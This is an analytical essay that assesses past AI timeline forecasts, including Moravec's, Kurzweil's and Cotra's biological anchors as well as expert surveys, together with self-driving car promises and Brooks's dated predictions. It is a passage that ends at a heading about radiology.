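Data-center chips reached almost exactly Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second, counted in 16-bit operations, four years before his deadline. The match is rough, because this is the peak speed of the chip alone and Moravec was writing about home computers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) also finds that mixing 16-bit and 4-bit speeds in one trend, as some popular accounts do, gives nearly double the true rate of progress. Still, getting within a small factor is impressive for a forecast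 made 28 years earlier.

Kurzweil's figure was more than 200 times too high for the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts recent growth in performance per dollar at 49% a year, and at that rate $1,000 will buy his 2 × 10¹⁶ in about 2039. The wait would then be 38 years instead of the 22 he forecast, a delay factor of 1.7. Dan Luu, who has reviewed the records of several well-known futurists, blames Kurzweil's assumption of double-exponential growth. Luu says Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored what was producing it, at a time when even undergraduate engineering courses taught that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed.

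Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, allows a much broader test, because it contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. The scores depend heavily on who did the marking:

| Predictions | Marked by | Judged right | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2%, plus 12% "partially correct" |
| For 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| For 2009 | A second group of volunteers | 30% | 57% |
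| For 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

The top row is from Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), which counted predictions as "essentially correct" when they were a few years from coming true. The volunteer scores for 2009 are from Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), and those for 2019 are from Slashdot. In both sets, "weakly true" counts as right and "weakly false" as wrong. Luu marked a different list, taken from Wikipedia, and gave Kurzweil 7%.

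Some of the disagreement is about wording. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this as correct because people clipped iPods to their sleeves. Armstrong still considers 30% much better than chance for predictions this specific. The drop between 2009 and 2019 is consistent with Kurzweil expecting everything to accelerate, an error that grows with time. But these percentages are weak evidence about the accuracy of his AI dates. Five predictions that every volunteer marked false for 2019 were about virtual reality and lifelike phone calls, and a reader commenting on Armstrong's results thought the software predictions, such as speech recognition and machine translation, had turned out much more accurate than the ones about hardware and biology.

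### Running a brain and training one

Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second is for running a humanlike program that already exists. Modern AI systems get their abilities from training, which takes far more computation than running them. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 10²³ operations to train. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, that training would take a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

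*Bio Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, relays a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, that Moravec ignored training. This is slightly unfair, because Moravec wrote in 1998 that factories might train robots on supercomputers with 1,000 times the power of the robot's own computer, though he didn't account for this training when he forecast a date.

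The 32 years are also a problem for the whole method. By Moravec's estimate, a person's brain performs about 10²³ operations by the age of 32. GPT-3 had already used that much computation and was nowhere near an adult's general ability, so the algorithms or the data must have mattered a great deal. Shane Legg, who later cofounded DeepMind, had written in a blog post at the end of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any longer and that the main question was finding the right algorithms. Legg's most likely year for roughly human-level AI was 2025, with a 90% range of 2018 to 2036, so that forecast is still open.

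### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy rebuilt the method around training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI). In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined TAI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her calculation gives the date when a developer could pay for a system capable of causing that growth, which is earlier than the date of the growth itself.

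Nobody knows how much computation that takes, so Cotra used six guesses based on biology, which Epoch AI summarizes:

- **Lifetime:** the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32.
- **Evolution:** all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.
- **Neural network (three versions):** the cost of training a network with the brain's processing power, using measured relationships between a network's size and the data it needs. The versions assume short, medium and long "horizons", meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system helped.
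- **Genome:** the cost of training a network with the brain's processing power but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

A longer horizon multiplies the computation needed for training. If the system has to act for an hour before anyone can tell whether a change was an improvement, each lesson takes 3,600 times as much computation as it would if a second were enough. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety center, Cotra gave the three neural network anchors a combined probability of 65% and the other three 25%, leaving 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

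She then projected how fast developers would close the gap. Each year, companies spend more on training, each dollar buys more computation, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. Multiplying the three growth factors gives the growth of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. For example, doubling the computation and halving the amount the algorithms need for the same result quadruples effective compute. Forecasters still use this unit. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), for example, uses it to compare the pace of AI progress in 2026 with that in 2025.

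Cotra's median date was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her median to 2040 and gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, more hope that training on short tasks would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress since 2020.

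### Which inputs were wrong

In 2026 Alexander revisited the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared the inputs to a 2023 successor to Cotra's model with data that Epoch AI had collected since. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computation, so she had more or less foreseen the build-out of data centers. Her big mistake was to assume that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the measured figure was 3.0.

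Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on this input. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image recognition. They found that matching the best program of 2012 took 44 times less computation by 2019, so the requirement halved every 16 months (efficiency grew about 1.7 times a year). Cotra thought this was too fast for transformative AI, because researchers can't aim directly at a system nobody has built, as they can at a narrow benchmark. She therefore lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years. Alexander says later research suggested adjusting in the opposite direction, because measured progress is much slower on easy tasks, such as matching a 2012 image program, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

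Alexander describes the gap to be closed as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². In a simple version of the calculation, if effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, closing the gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(*g*) years.

| | Computation, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to cover 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 21.6 |
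| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13.0 |
| Epoch AI's rates | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Correcting that one input makes the date more than eight years earlier, moving it from about 2042 to 2033 if the count starts in 2020. Correcting the growth in computation as well moves it earlier by little more than another year. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she spread her probability over many targets, some much further away. When Crox put the newer figures into the 2023 model, which also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, the model's date moved from 2043 to 2030.

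This shows that the inputs were wrong, but not yet that 2052 was, because Alexander compares Cotra's date with what forecasters now expect, and economic growth is nowhere near ten times faster. If the forecasters' dates prove too early, hers could still look reasonable.

Cotra could have caught the problem earlier. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* asked in 2022 whether she was still assuming a doubling every two and a half years, when newer data suggested one year. A pseudonymous blogger, Nostalgebraist, had also complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, pointed out a related flaw, that Cotra entered some of the most important growth rates as single values instead of ranges, which made the final spread of dates too narrow.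 That spread gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

A more suspicious reading is that a forecaster can get whatever date seems respectable from a model with this many uncertain inputs. One reader of Alexander's article observed that Cotra's 2022 update made about five changes that shortened the timeline, and none was just a faster rate of algorithmic progress. This shows that she could have moved the date by a decade in several different ways, though not that she worked backwards from an answer.

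### Does the brain's computing power matter at all?

Yudkowsky rejected the approach altogether because the brain's computation is only the amount that one design uses, and researchers might find a design that works quite differently. Brooks made a similar point with airplanes and rockets, but he took it as a reason to expect a long wait, while Yudkowsky thought a new design would probably bring AI sooner.

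Brains and machines may also need different amounts of computing power. A commenter on Cotra's update pointed out that an animal can't double the experience it learns from without living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, while a developer can often just collect more data. Brains may therefore have evolved to be larger than a machine would need to be for the same ability. Another commenter replied that people become fluent on a tiny fraction of the text used to train language models, which suggests that machines learn less efficiently. Training data may also run short. Cotra's median system needed 22 trillion pieces of data, and one estimate put the supply of public text at 3.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

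Alexander replies that the approach has worked so far. Most of the improvement since 2020 has come from more computation and steadily better algorithms, and no new paradigm has made the measurements useless. The brain estimate also doesn't need to be precise, because an error of a factor of 1,000 moves the date by 5.4 years at Cotra's growth rate and by only 2.9 at Epoch AI's. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, made a more modest defense on his blog, Cold Takes, arguing that if the trends hold, the computation required by even the most demanding anchors will probably become affordable this century.

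This is a good defense of tracking computation, but a weaker one of using the brain as the target. If a thousandfold error hardly matters, then almost any large target would have given a similar date, and the success of scaling since 2020 can't show that the brain's computation is the right target. Alexander himself isn't sure whether averaging the anchors was sound or just lucky.

Yudkowsky was also right about the direction of the error, though not for the reason he stressed. He expected AI well before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or researchers would find something better. So far, the first has happened. Many other critics called the report too speculative to take seriously and kept assuming that nothing dramatic was near. As Alexander points out, an uncertain estimate of 2052 could just as easily have been too late as too early.

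## Studies and surveys of AI predictions, 2012 to 2026

Cotra wrote down her assumptions, so other people could find the one that was wrong. Nobody can do that with most AI timelines, because the forecaster gives only a date. The best way to judge such a date is to see how accurate similar people's predictions have been. Since 2012, several researchers have tried to find out, first by collecting old predictions and later by polling thousands of people who work on AI.

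### Ninety-five old predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published their study of AI predictions in 2012. Sotala and several helpers had gathered all the predictions they could find since Turing, 257 of them, including arguments that machines can never think. Only 95 gave or implied a date for human-level AI. Few of those came with a probability, so Armstrong had to interpret them. He took the middle of a range, and if someone gave a year a 50% chance, he used that year. He counted a survey of many experts as one prediction, that of its median respondent. Some people had predicted only partial AI and others superintelligence. He left their dates unchanged because the two groups were about the same size.

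These choices lost some information. Armstrong found no prediction made before the 1990s for a date more than 50 years away, but 42% of the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 poll had chosen a date that far away.

Over a third of the 95 predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. The pattern hardly changed over the decades, so people writing around 2010 expected about the same wait as people whose predicted dates had already passed. Armstrong thought well-informed experts were extremely unlikely to give the same spread of answers as their mistaken predecessors, and that biases probably explained both sets of predictions.

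A constant predicted wait suggests that forecasters weren't learning much over time, but it is little evidence of when AI will come. If people in every decade say AI is 20 years away, the ones who say it 20 years before AI arrives will be right.

Armstrong also compared 62 experts with 33 amateurs, such as journalists and other writers, and found little difference between their predicted dates. AI Impacts warned in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that errors in the analysis had put this finding in doubt. Even if it holds, it may mean that experts know nothing useful about dates, or that amateurs repeat what experts tell them.

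Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law, a popular theory that people predict that important technologies will arrive shortly before their own deaths. He assumed that everyone lives to about 80 and compared each person's expected year of death with the year they predicted for AI. The two dates were within five years of each other in only 6 of the 37 predictions he checked. In a separate count of each person's earliest prediction, 27 of 46 people gave a date after their own expected death. AI Impacts agreed that the Maes-Garreau effect is probably not substantial.

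### Optimists and bold forecasts

AI Impacts thought two other biases make forecasts too early. People who expect AI to succeed are more likely to spend a career on it, and AI Impacts guessed that this makes a group's median date about two decades earlier. People who expect AI soon also have more reason to publish a forecast than people who expect it in a century, which AI Impacts thought makes public statements earlier by less than a decade.

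These sizes are rough judgments. If they are about right, a group of enthusiasts who predict 20 years might have predicted 40 without the first bias, a difference as large as many of the disagreements between forecasters.

Polling a whole field removes most of the second bias, because it includes people who would never have published a date, but it can't remove the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still lists optimism about the field's potential as a likely bias in expert surveys.

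### Four surveys of researchers

Müller and Bostrom reported an early poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 50% by about 2040 to 2050 and 90% by 2075.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has since led four larger surveys with almost the same questions. The questions concern HLMI, which requires machines to beat people at every task. Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. They are also asked to "think feasibility, not adoption", so their answers are forecasts of capability.

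| Survey | People in the sample | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Years ahead | Even chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 17% | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They had first reported the 2022 date as 2059, but revised it to 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. The 2023 survey's estimates also included a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

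Grace's team published the December 2024 survey 21 months later, in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

A response rate of 10% or 15% leaves plenty of room for bias, which Grace has tried to limit. For the 2023 survey, the team collected the names of everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and found working email addresses for about 18,500 of them. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot that offered payment to only one of two groups. After comparing the response rates, the team offered everyone $50. Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ* that the invitation also obscured the topic, so strong views about the future of AI were less likely to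 affect who replied. Grace notes that another large survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%.

The 2024 survey sampled researchers from published papers, so it probably underrepresents those at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. These researchers have seen the strongest models before anyone else, but they also work where enthusiasm for AI is probably highest, so it isn't clear that including more of them would make the predicted dates more accurate.

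### All tasks or all occupations

The last column of the table is hard to reconcile with the HLMI dates. In every survey, the date for all occupations has been more than half a century later than the date for all tasks. It should be no later, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too.

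Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ. People who got the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have thought more about physical work when they read "occupations", or answered about adoption despite instructions not to. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed, but that would explain the gap only if many respondents expected a disaster.

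Whether researchers became more or less optimistic between 2016 and 2022 also depends on which question is used. Their date for all tasks moved one year earlier, while their date for all occupations moved 26 years later. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found evidence that the tasks date gets far more publicity. Bold forecasts can therefore get more attention even when a survey is careful, because people choose which of its results to repeat.

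A second framing effect comes from the form of the question. Half of the respondents are given a probability and asked for the number of years, while the other half are given a number of years and asked for the probability. In 2023, the first group's median estimate was a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. The second group's median was a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. For the automation of all occupations, the first group's median was a 50% chance within 70 years, and the second group's was a 10% chance within 50 years.

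Nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate answers, so Grace's team weights them equally. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander suspects that many respondents had never thought about the question and made up an answer on the spot. Someone who builds vision software or robot arms is an expert on AI, but not necessarily on when machines will be able to do everything.

### From thousands of answers to one date

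No respondent gives the whole curve that the surveys publish. Each one gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to those three points. This is a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, and it supplies a probability of HLMI by every future year. They then average all the curves. If Pᵢ(t) is person i's probability of HLMI by year t, the combined probability for n people is

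P(t) = [P₁(t) + P₂(t) + … + Pₙ(t)] ÷ n

The headline date is the year in which P(t) reaches 50%, which isn't necessarily the year a typical researcher expects HLMI. If one person gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, though neither person's estimate is close to that.

Adamczewski checked how much these steps affect the result. A curve with only two adjustable numbers often can't pass through three points, so some of the fits are poor. One person gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Still, the combined results hardly changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three points.

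The method of averaging matters more. When asked how likely it was that all occupations could be automated by 2040 or 2060, most people gave very low probabilities, but a minority gave high ones, which pulls the mean well above the median. When Adamczewski pooled the tasks and occupations questions and used medians, the 2023 survey yielded a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

Adamczewski has very low confidence that medians are better than means here, so 2073 isn't clearly a better answer than 2047. The disagreement between respondents is more informative than either date. The middle half of researchers gave chances from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

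### Go and the 2016 milestones

HLMI hasn't arrived, so nobody can score those dates yet. Smaller milestones allow a better test.

One of the best-known understated forecasts was about the board game Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs of the time, told Wired that it might take ten years for a machine to beat a top player without a handicap. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than two years later, which gives a delay factor of about 0.2. Most other people had also expected it to take years longer.

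AlphaGo had already won by the time of Grace's first survey, so she asked when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only about 50,000 games, as many as those players have played themselves. The median forecast was 2024 or 2025. This milestone is harder than the one AlphaGo reached, so AlphaGo's victory doesn't show that the forecast was too late.

Grace's 2016 survey covered 32 milestones. In June 2023 Alexander compared the median forecasts with what had happened and concluded that the experts got the overall pace "just right". He also looked up the 2022 survey's forecasts for the same milestones.

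| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached, as judged in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
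| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
| Beat the best Go players after 50,000 games | 2024 or 2025 | 2032 | Not yet |

Alexander counted six forecasts in the 2016 survey that were too early and six that were too late. The dates in his full table suggest that eight were too early if small misses count, but the errors don't lean strongly either way. Only the Angry Birds forecast had missed the experts' 90% confidence range.

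This verdict was still provisional in 2023, because another fifteen milestones had forecast dates of 2024 or later and hadn't yet happened. The 2016 panel was about right on the milestones it expected within ten years, but its date for at least one of these fifteen was decades too late. It expected AI to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in 2066, and AI had done so by 2026.

### Why the 2022 panel did worse

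The 2022 survey came after six more years of progress, but its forecasts were much worse. Nine milestones arrived before its median dates, and none arrived on or after them. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that early.

AI had already reached three of the nine milestones before the survey. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the panel expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that the questions covered only things AI had not yet done. That assumption can't explain the forecasts for another five milestones, which ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. The panel had expected those to take between four and ten years.

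Optimism in the field can't explain this, since it would have made the dates too early. Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for the problem's difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. An easy problem sounds about three years away, a moderately hard one five to ten, and a very hard one about fifty. This resembles the joke known as Platt's law, that AI is always 30 years away.

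Comparing the two surveys tests this. If forecasters stick to a calendar date, each milestone's median date should stay the same unless there is news. If they always predict the same wait, the date should slip by six years between 2016 and 2022. The typical milestone slipped by three years, halfway between these outcomes, even though AI progressed rapidly over the period and the news should have moved many dates earlier.

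Habits like these can produce accurate forecasts by accident. Someone who always predicted that AI would write school essays in seven years would have been right in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022. The later panel also had little idea which milestones would come first. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order it expected and the actual order. The panel expected Angry Birds to be the first milestone AI reached, but AI still hadn't reached it when he wrote.

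This makes the 2016 result look more like luck than foresight, because a group with a reliable method should not have done so much worse with six more years of evidence. The evidence for this is limited, though, since few people answered both surveys and many of the milestones depended on the same advances in language models.

### What the earlier dates mean

The date researchers predicted for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) changed by one year between 2016 and 2022. After ChatGPT's release, it moved 13 years earlier by 2023 and another five years earlier by the end of 2024.

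The shift in 2023 was too large for differences in framing to explain. Even the half of the 2023 sample that was asked the question in the form that produced later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 38 for the whole 2022 sample. The predicted date for automating all occupations also moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference.

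The forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. Of the 32 in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. The date by which machines can do everything moved 13 years, which is odd when the dates for particular things barely moved. Perhaps ChatGPT convinced researchers that the remaining obstacles were smaller than they had thought. Or it may have changed the general mood, which affects answers to the vaguest question most.

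Repeated revisions in one direction are also a warning sign, because forecasters who use all their evidence would already have made any revision that others could predict. Three revisions are too few to prove much, and the first was tiny, but the pattern is consistent with researchers reacting slowly to good evidence. If they are, the 2042 date may still be too late.

Other groups give earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median date of 2030 for HLMI among people who chose to enter its 2025 forecasting exercise, though its definition of HLMI covers only cognitive tasks. Such volunteers are probably more excited about AI than most researchers, a bias AI Impacts described in 2015. But enthusiasm is not the only reason for early dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, people with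 proven forecasting records expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expected.

A small poll from October 2026 shows how much opinion has changed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five. Yet 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it exists or will within five years. They may expect a breakthrough that soon, or they may have answered each question separately, as people seem to have done when asked about tasks and occupations.

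The 2024 survey's estimate of 18 years until HLMI falls within the range of 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found among predictions going back to Turing. That could be a coincidence, since researchers' estimate was 45 years in 2016 and fell after real advances. The next survey will help show whether researchers are repeating the old pattern by keeping HLMI about 18 years away. A date that stays near 2042 or moves earlier would suggest that they are following the evidence.

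## Driverless cars and radiology: predictions of 2015 to 2020 and where they stand now

In her surveys, Grace tells researchers to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Most people who make or hear forecasts don't separate the two, which is partly why two of the best-known AI predictions of the late 2010s had the wrong dates, even though the technology behind them was real. Carmakers expected cars to drive themselves within a few years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought medical schools should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans.

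### What the companies promised

Forecasts about driverless cars were unusually easy to check, because companies gave dates and often numbers.

| Promise | Due | What happened | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016: a mass-produced car with no steering wheel, working as a taxi | 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 | Capability |
| Elon Musk, October 2016: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive by the deadline | Capability |
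| General Motors (GM), November 2017: robotaxis in big cities | 2019 | GM's Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022, and GM closed it in 2024 | Capability, then deployment |
| Waymo, March 2018: up to 20,000 new cars, enough for a million trips a day | 2022 | About 51,000 trips a day in California in September 2026 | Deployment |
| Musk, April 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | About 1,500 registered in Texas in November 2026 | Capability and deployment |

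*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty such predictions by senior executives. By Brooks's count, none of the eighteen due by the end of 2025 had come true, even late.

That count depends on a strict definition. In 2017 a self-driving car meant one that needed no human help, and usually one that a family could own. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, but remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck. Brooks says companies don't publish how often this happens, and that people believe it is every few miles. Passengers may not care, but it matters to the company, which wanted to save the cost of a driver and now has to pay for remote staff instead.

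### One mistake in 10,000 miles

Demonstrations misled people because they were too short to show how often rare mistakes happen. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles on average. A 20-mile demonstration has about a 0.2% chance of including one. An investor who takes a hundred of these rides still has an 82% chance of never seeing a mistake. But 1,000 of these cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would make an average of ten dangerous mistakes a day.

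Going from one mistake in 10,000 miles to one in a million requires a car to become 100 times as reliable, which takes nearly seven doublings. If reliability doubled every year, the car would look finished to passengers for almost seven years before it was ready.

Proving that a car is safe also takes a lot of driving. If a car makes one mistake every *N* miles on average, its chance of driving *m* miles without one is about e^(−m/N). This falls to 5% when *m* is about 3*N*, so a company needs roughly 3*N* miles without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below one every *N* miles. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so to show from deaths alone that its cars do better, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. Minor crashes are more common, so a company can measure their rate sooner, but they are an imperfect guide to fatal ones.

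Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* puts Waymo's total at more than 200 million miles without a driver. Tesla had disclosed 380,000 such miles by July 2026 and reported no notable incidents. This is weak evidence about serious crashes, since a car that averaged one every million miles would still have a 68% chance of having none in 380,000 miles.

Many rare situations are also hard for engineers to list in advance. Brooks describes a delivery outside his house on a steep San Francisco street, where a nine-foot load stuck out from the back of a truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past, and each time he stood in front of it to stop it. A human driver would have seen what was going on and turned around.

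Other rare events affect a whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so waiting cars blocked intersections. A company with only enough remote staff for an average day will have too few during such an event.

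### Cruise, Waymo and Tesla

Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the center of a major American city. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit. Cruise did not fully disclose what had happened, and California suspended its driverless permits. GM stopped the service that year and disbanded it in December 2024. Cruise also admitted that people had been intervening a few percent of the time.

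Waymo kept growing, from three metropolitan areas at the start of 2025 to five at the end. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities by September 2026. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month. That is a substantial business, but only about one ride a day for every 770 people in the state. The cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove.

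The expansion has also had setbacks. Brooks reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. On 4 July its cars contributed to hours of traffic jams across northern San Francisco.

In November 2025, Tesla named Las Vegas, Phoenix, Dallas, Houston and Miami as its next robotaxi cities. It had earlier said it would offer the service to half the US population by the end of that year, according to Teslarati's *Tesla confirms Robotaxi is heading to five new cities in the U.S*. When the year ended, the service was not operating in any of the five cities.

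Tesla partly caught up in 2026. Its driverless mileage passed one million miles in early September and reached nearly two million by the end of the month. By mid-November, its service ran around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). The round-the-clock service covers Dallas, Houston and Miami, among others, but not Las Vegas or Phoenix. In the San Francisco area, Tesla's cars still carry a safety driver.

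Fleet sizes are harder to compare. On 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, but Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) warns that a registered car may not be carrying riders. In June, Austin officials counted about 50 Teslas and more than 250 Waymos in service in the city, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026).

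The original idea, a private car that drives its owner anywhere, is still some way off. Tesla now says customers' cars may drive without supervision from the second quarter of 2027, but UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports that this would apply only in the zones where Tesla already runs taxis. Some customers who paid for self-driving software years ago have learned that their car's computer can't run the unsupervised version.

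### Brooks's predictions of 2018

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and he has scored them every year since. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up pretty well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, though many readers in 2018 had thought them very pessimistic.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position in 2026 | Verdict |
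|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026, with remote helpers | Held |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo serves 14 cities | Likely to hold |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Too pessimistic |
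| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Held, but too optimistic |
| A major city keeps human drivers out of a large area | Between 2027 and 2031 | No city has seriously considered it, except perhaps Singapore | Probably too optimistic |
| AI researchers agree on the next big thing after deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 | Held |

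A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. If electric cars never reach 30% of sales, the prediction still counts as correct. Brooks acknowledges this about his dates for people on Mars, which he now thinks were wildly optimistic but expects to mark as "not wrong". A high score on these predictions is therefore good evidence that the promises he was answering were too early, but weaker evidence that he knew when things would happen. Predictions with an end date are riskier, and he got the one about AI right, though he calls the exact year luck and says he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

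He still considers the 2032 taxi prediction not yet entirely wrong, because Waymo uses remote helpers and chooses some of the pick-up points itself. But passengers could use such a service about seven years after he made the prediction, and he had expected it to take at least fourteen.

Some of Brooks's newer forecasts have also been too pessimistic. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service, and that its planned taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. Tesla opened public rides in that car, the Cybercab, eight months later. In the summer Brooks argued that Waymo couldn't reach 50 cities in 2027 because it would have to expand fivefold from ten. Within weeks Waymo was open in 14 cities, which reduced the growth it needed to a factor of 3.6, though reaching 50 still looks unlikely. Brooks was right to doubt the promises of 2017,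 but he seems to have underestimated how quickly the surviving companies would expand.

Brooks's explanation for the bad forecasts is more useful than the score. He says that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people predict one from another as if they moved at the same speed. Hinton's remark about radiologists is an example of this mistake.

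### "People should stop training radiologists now"

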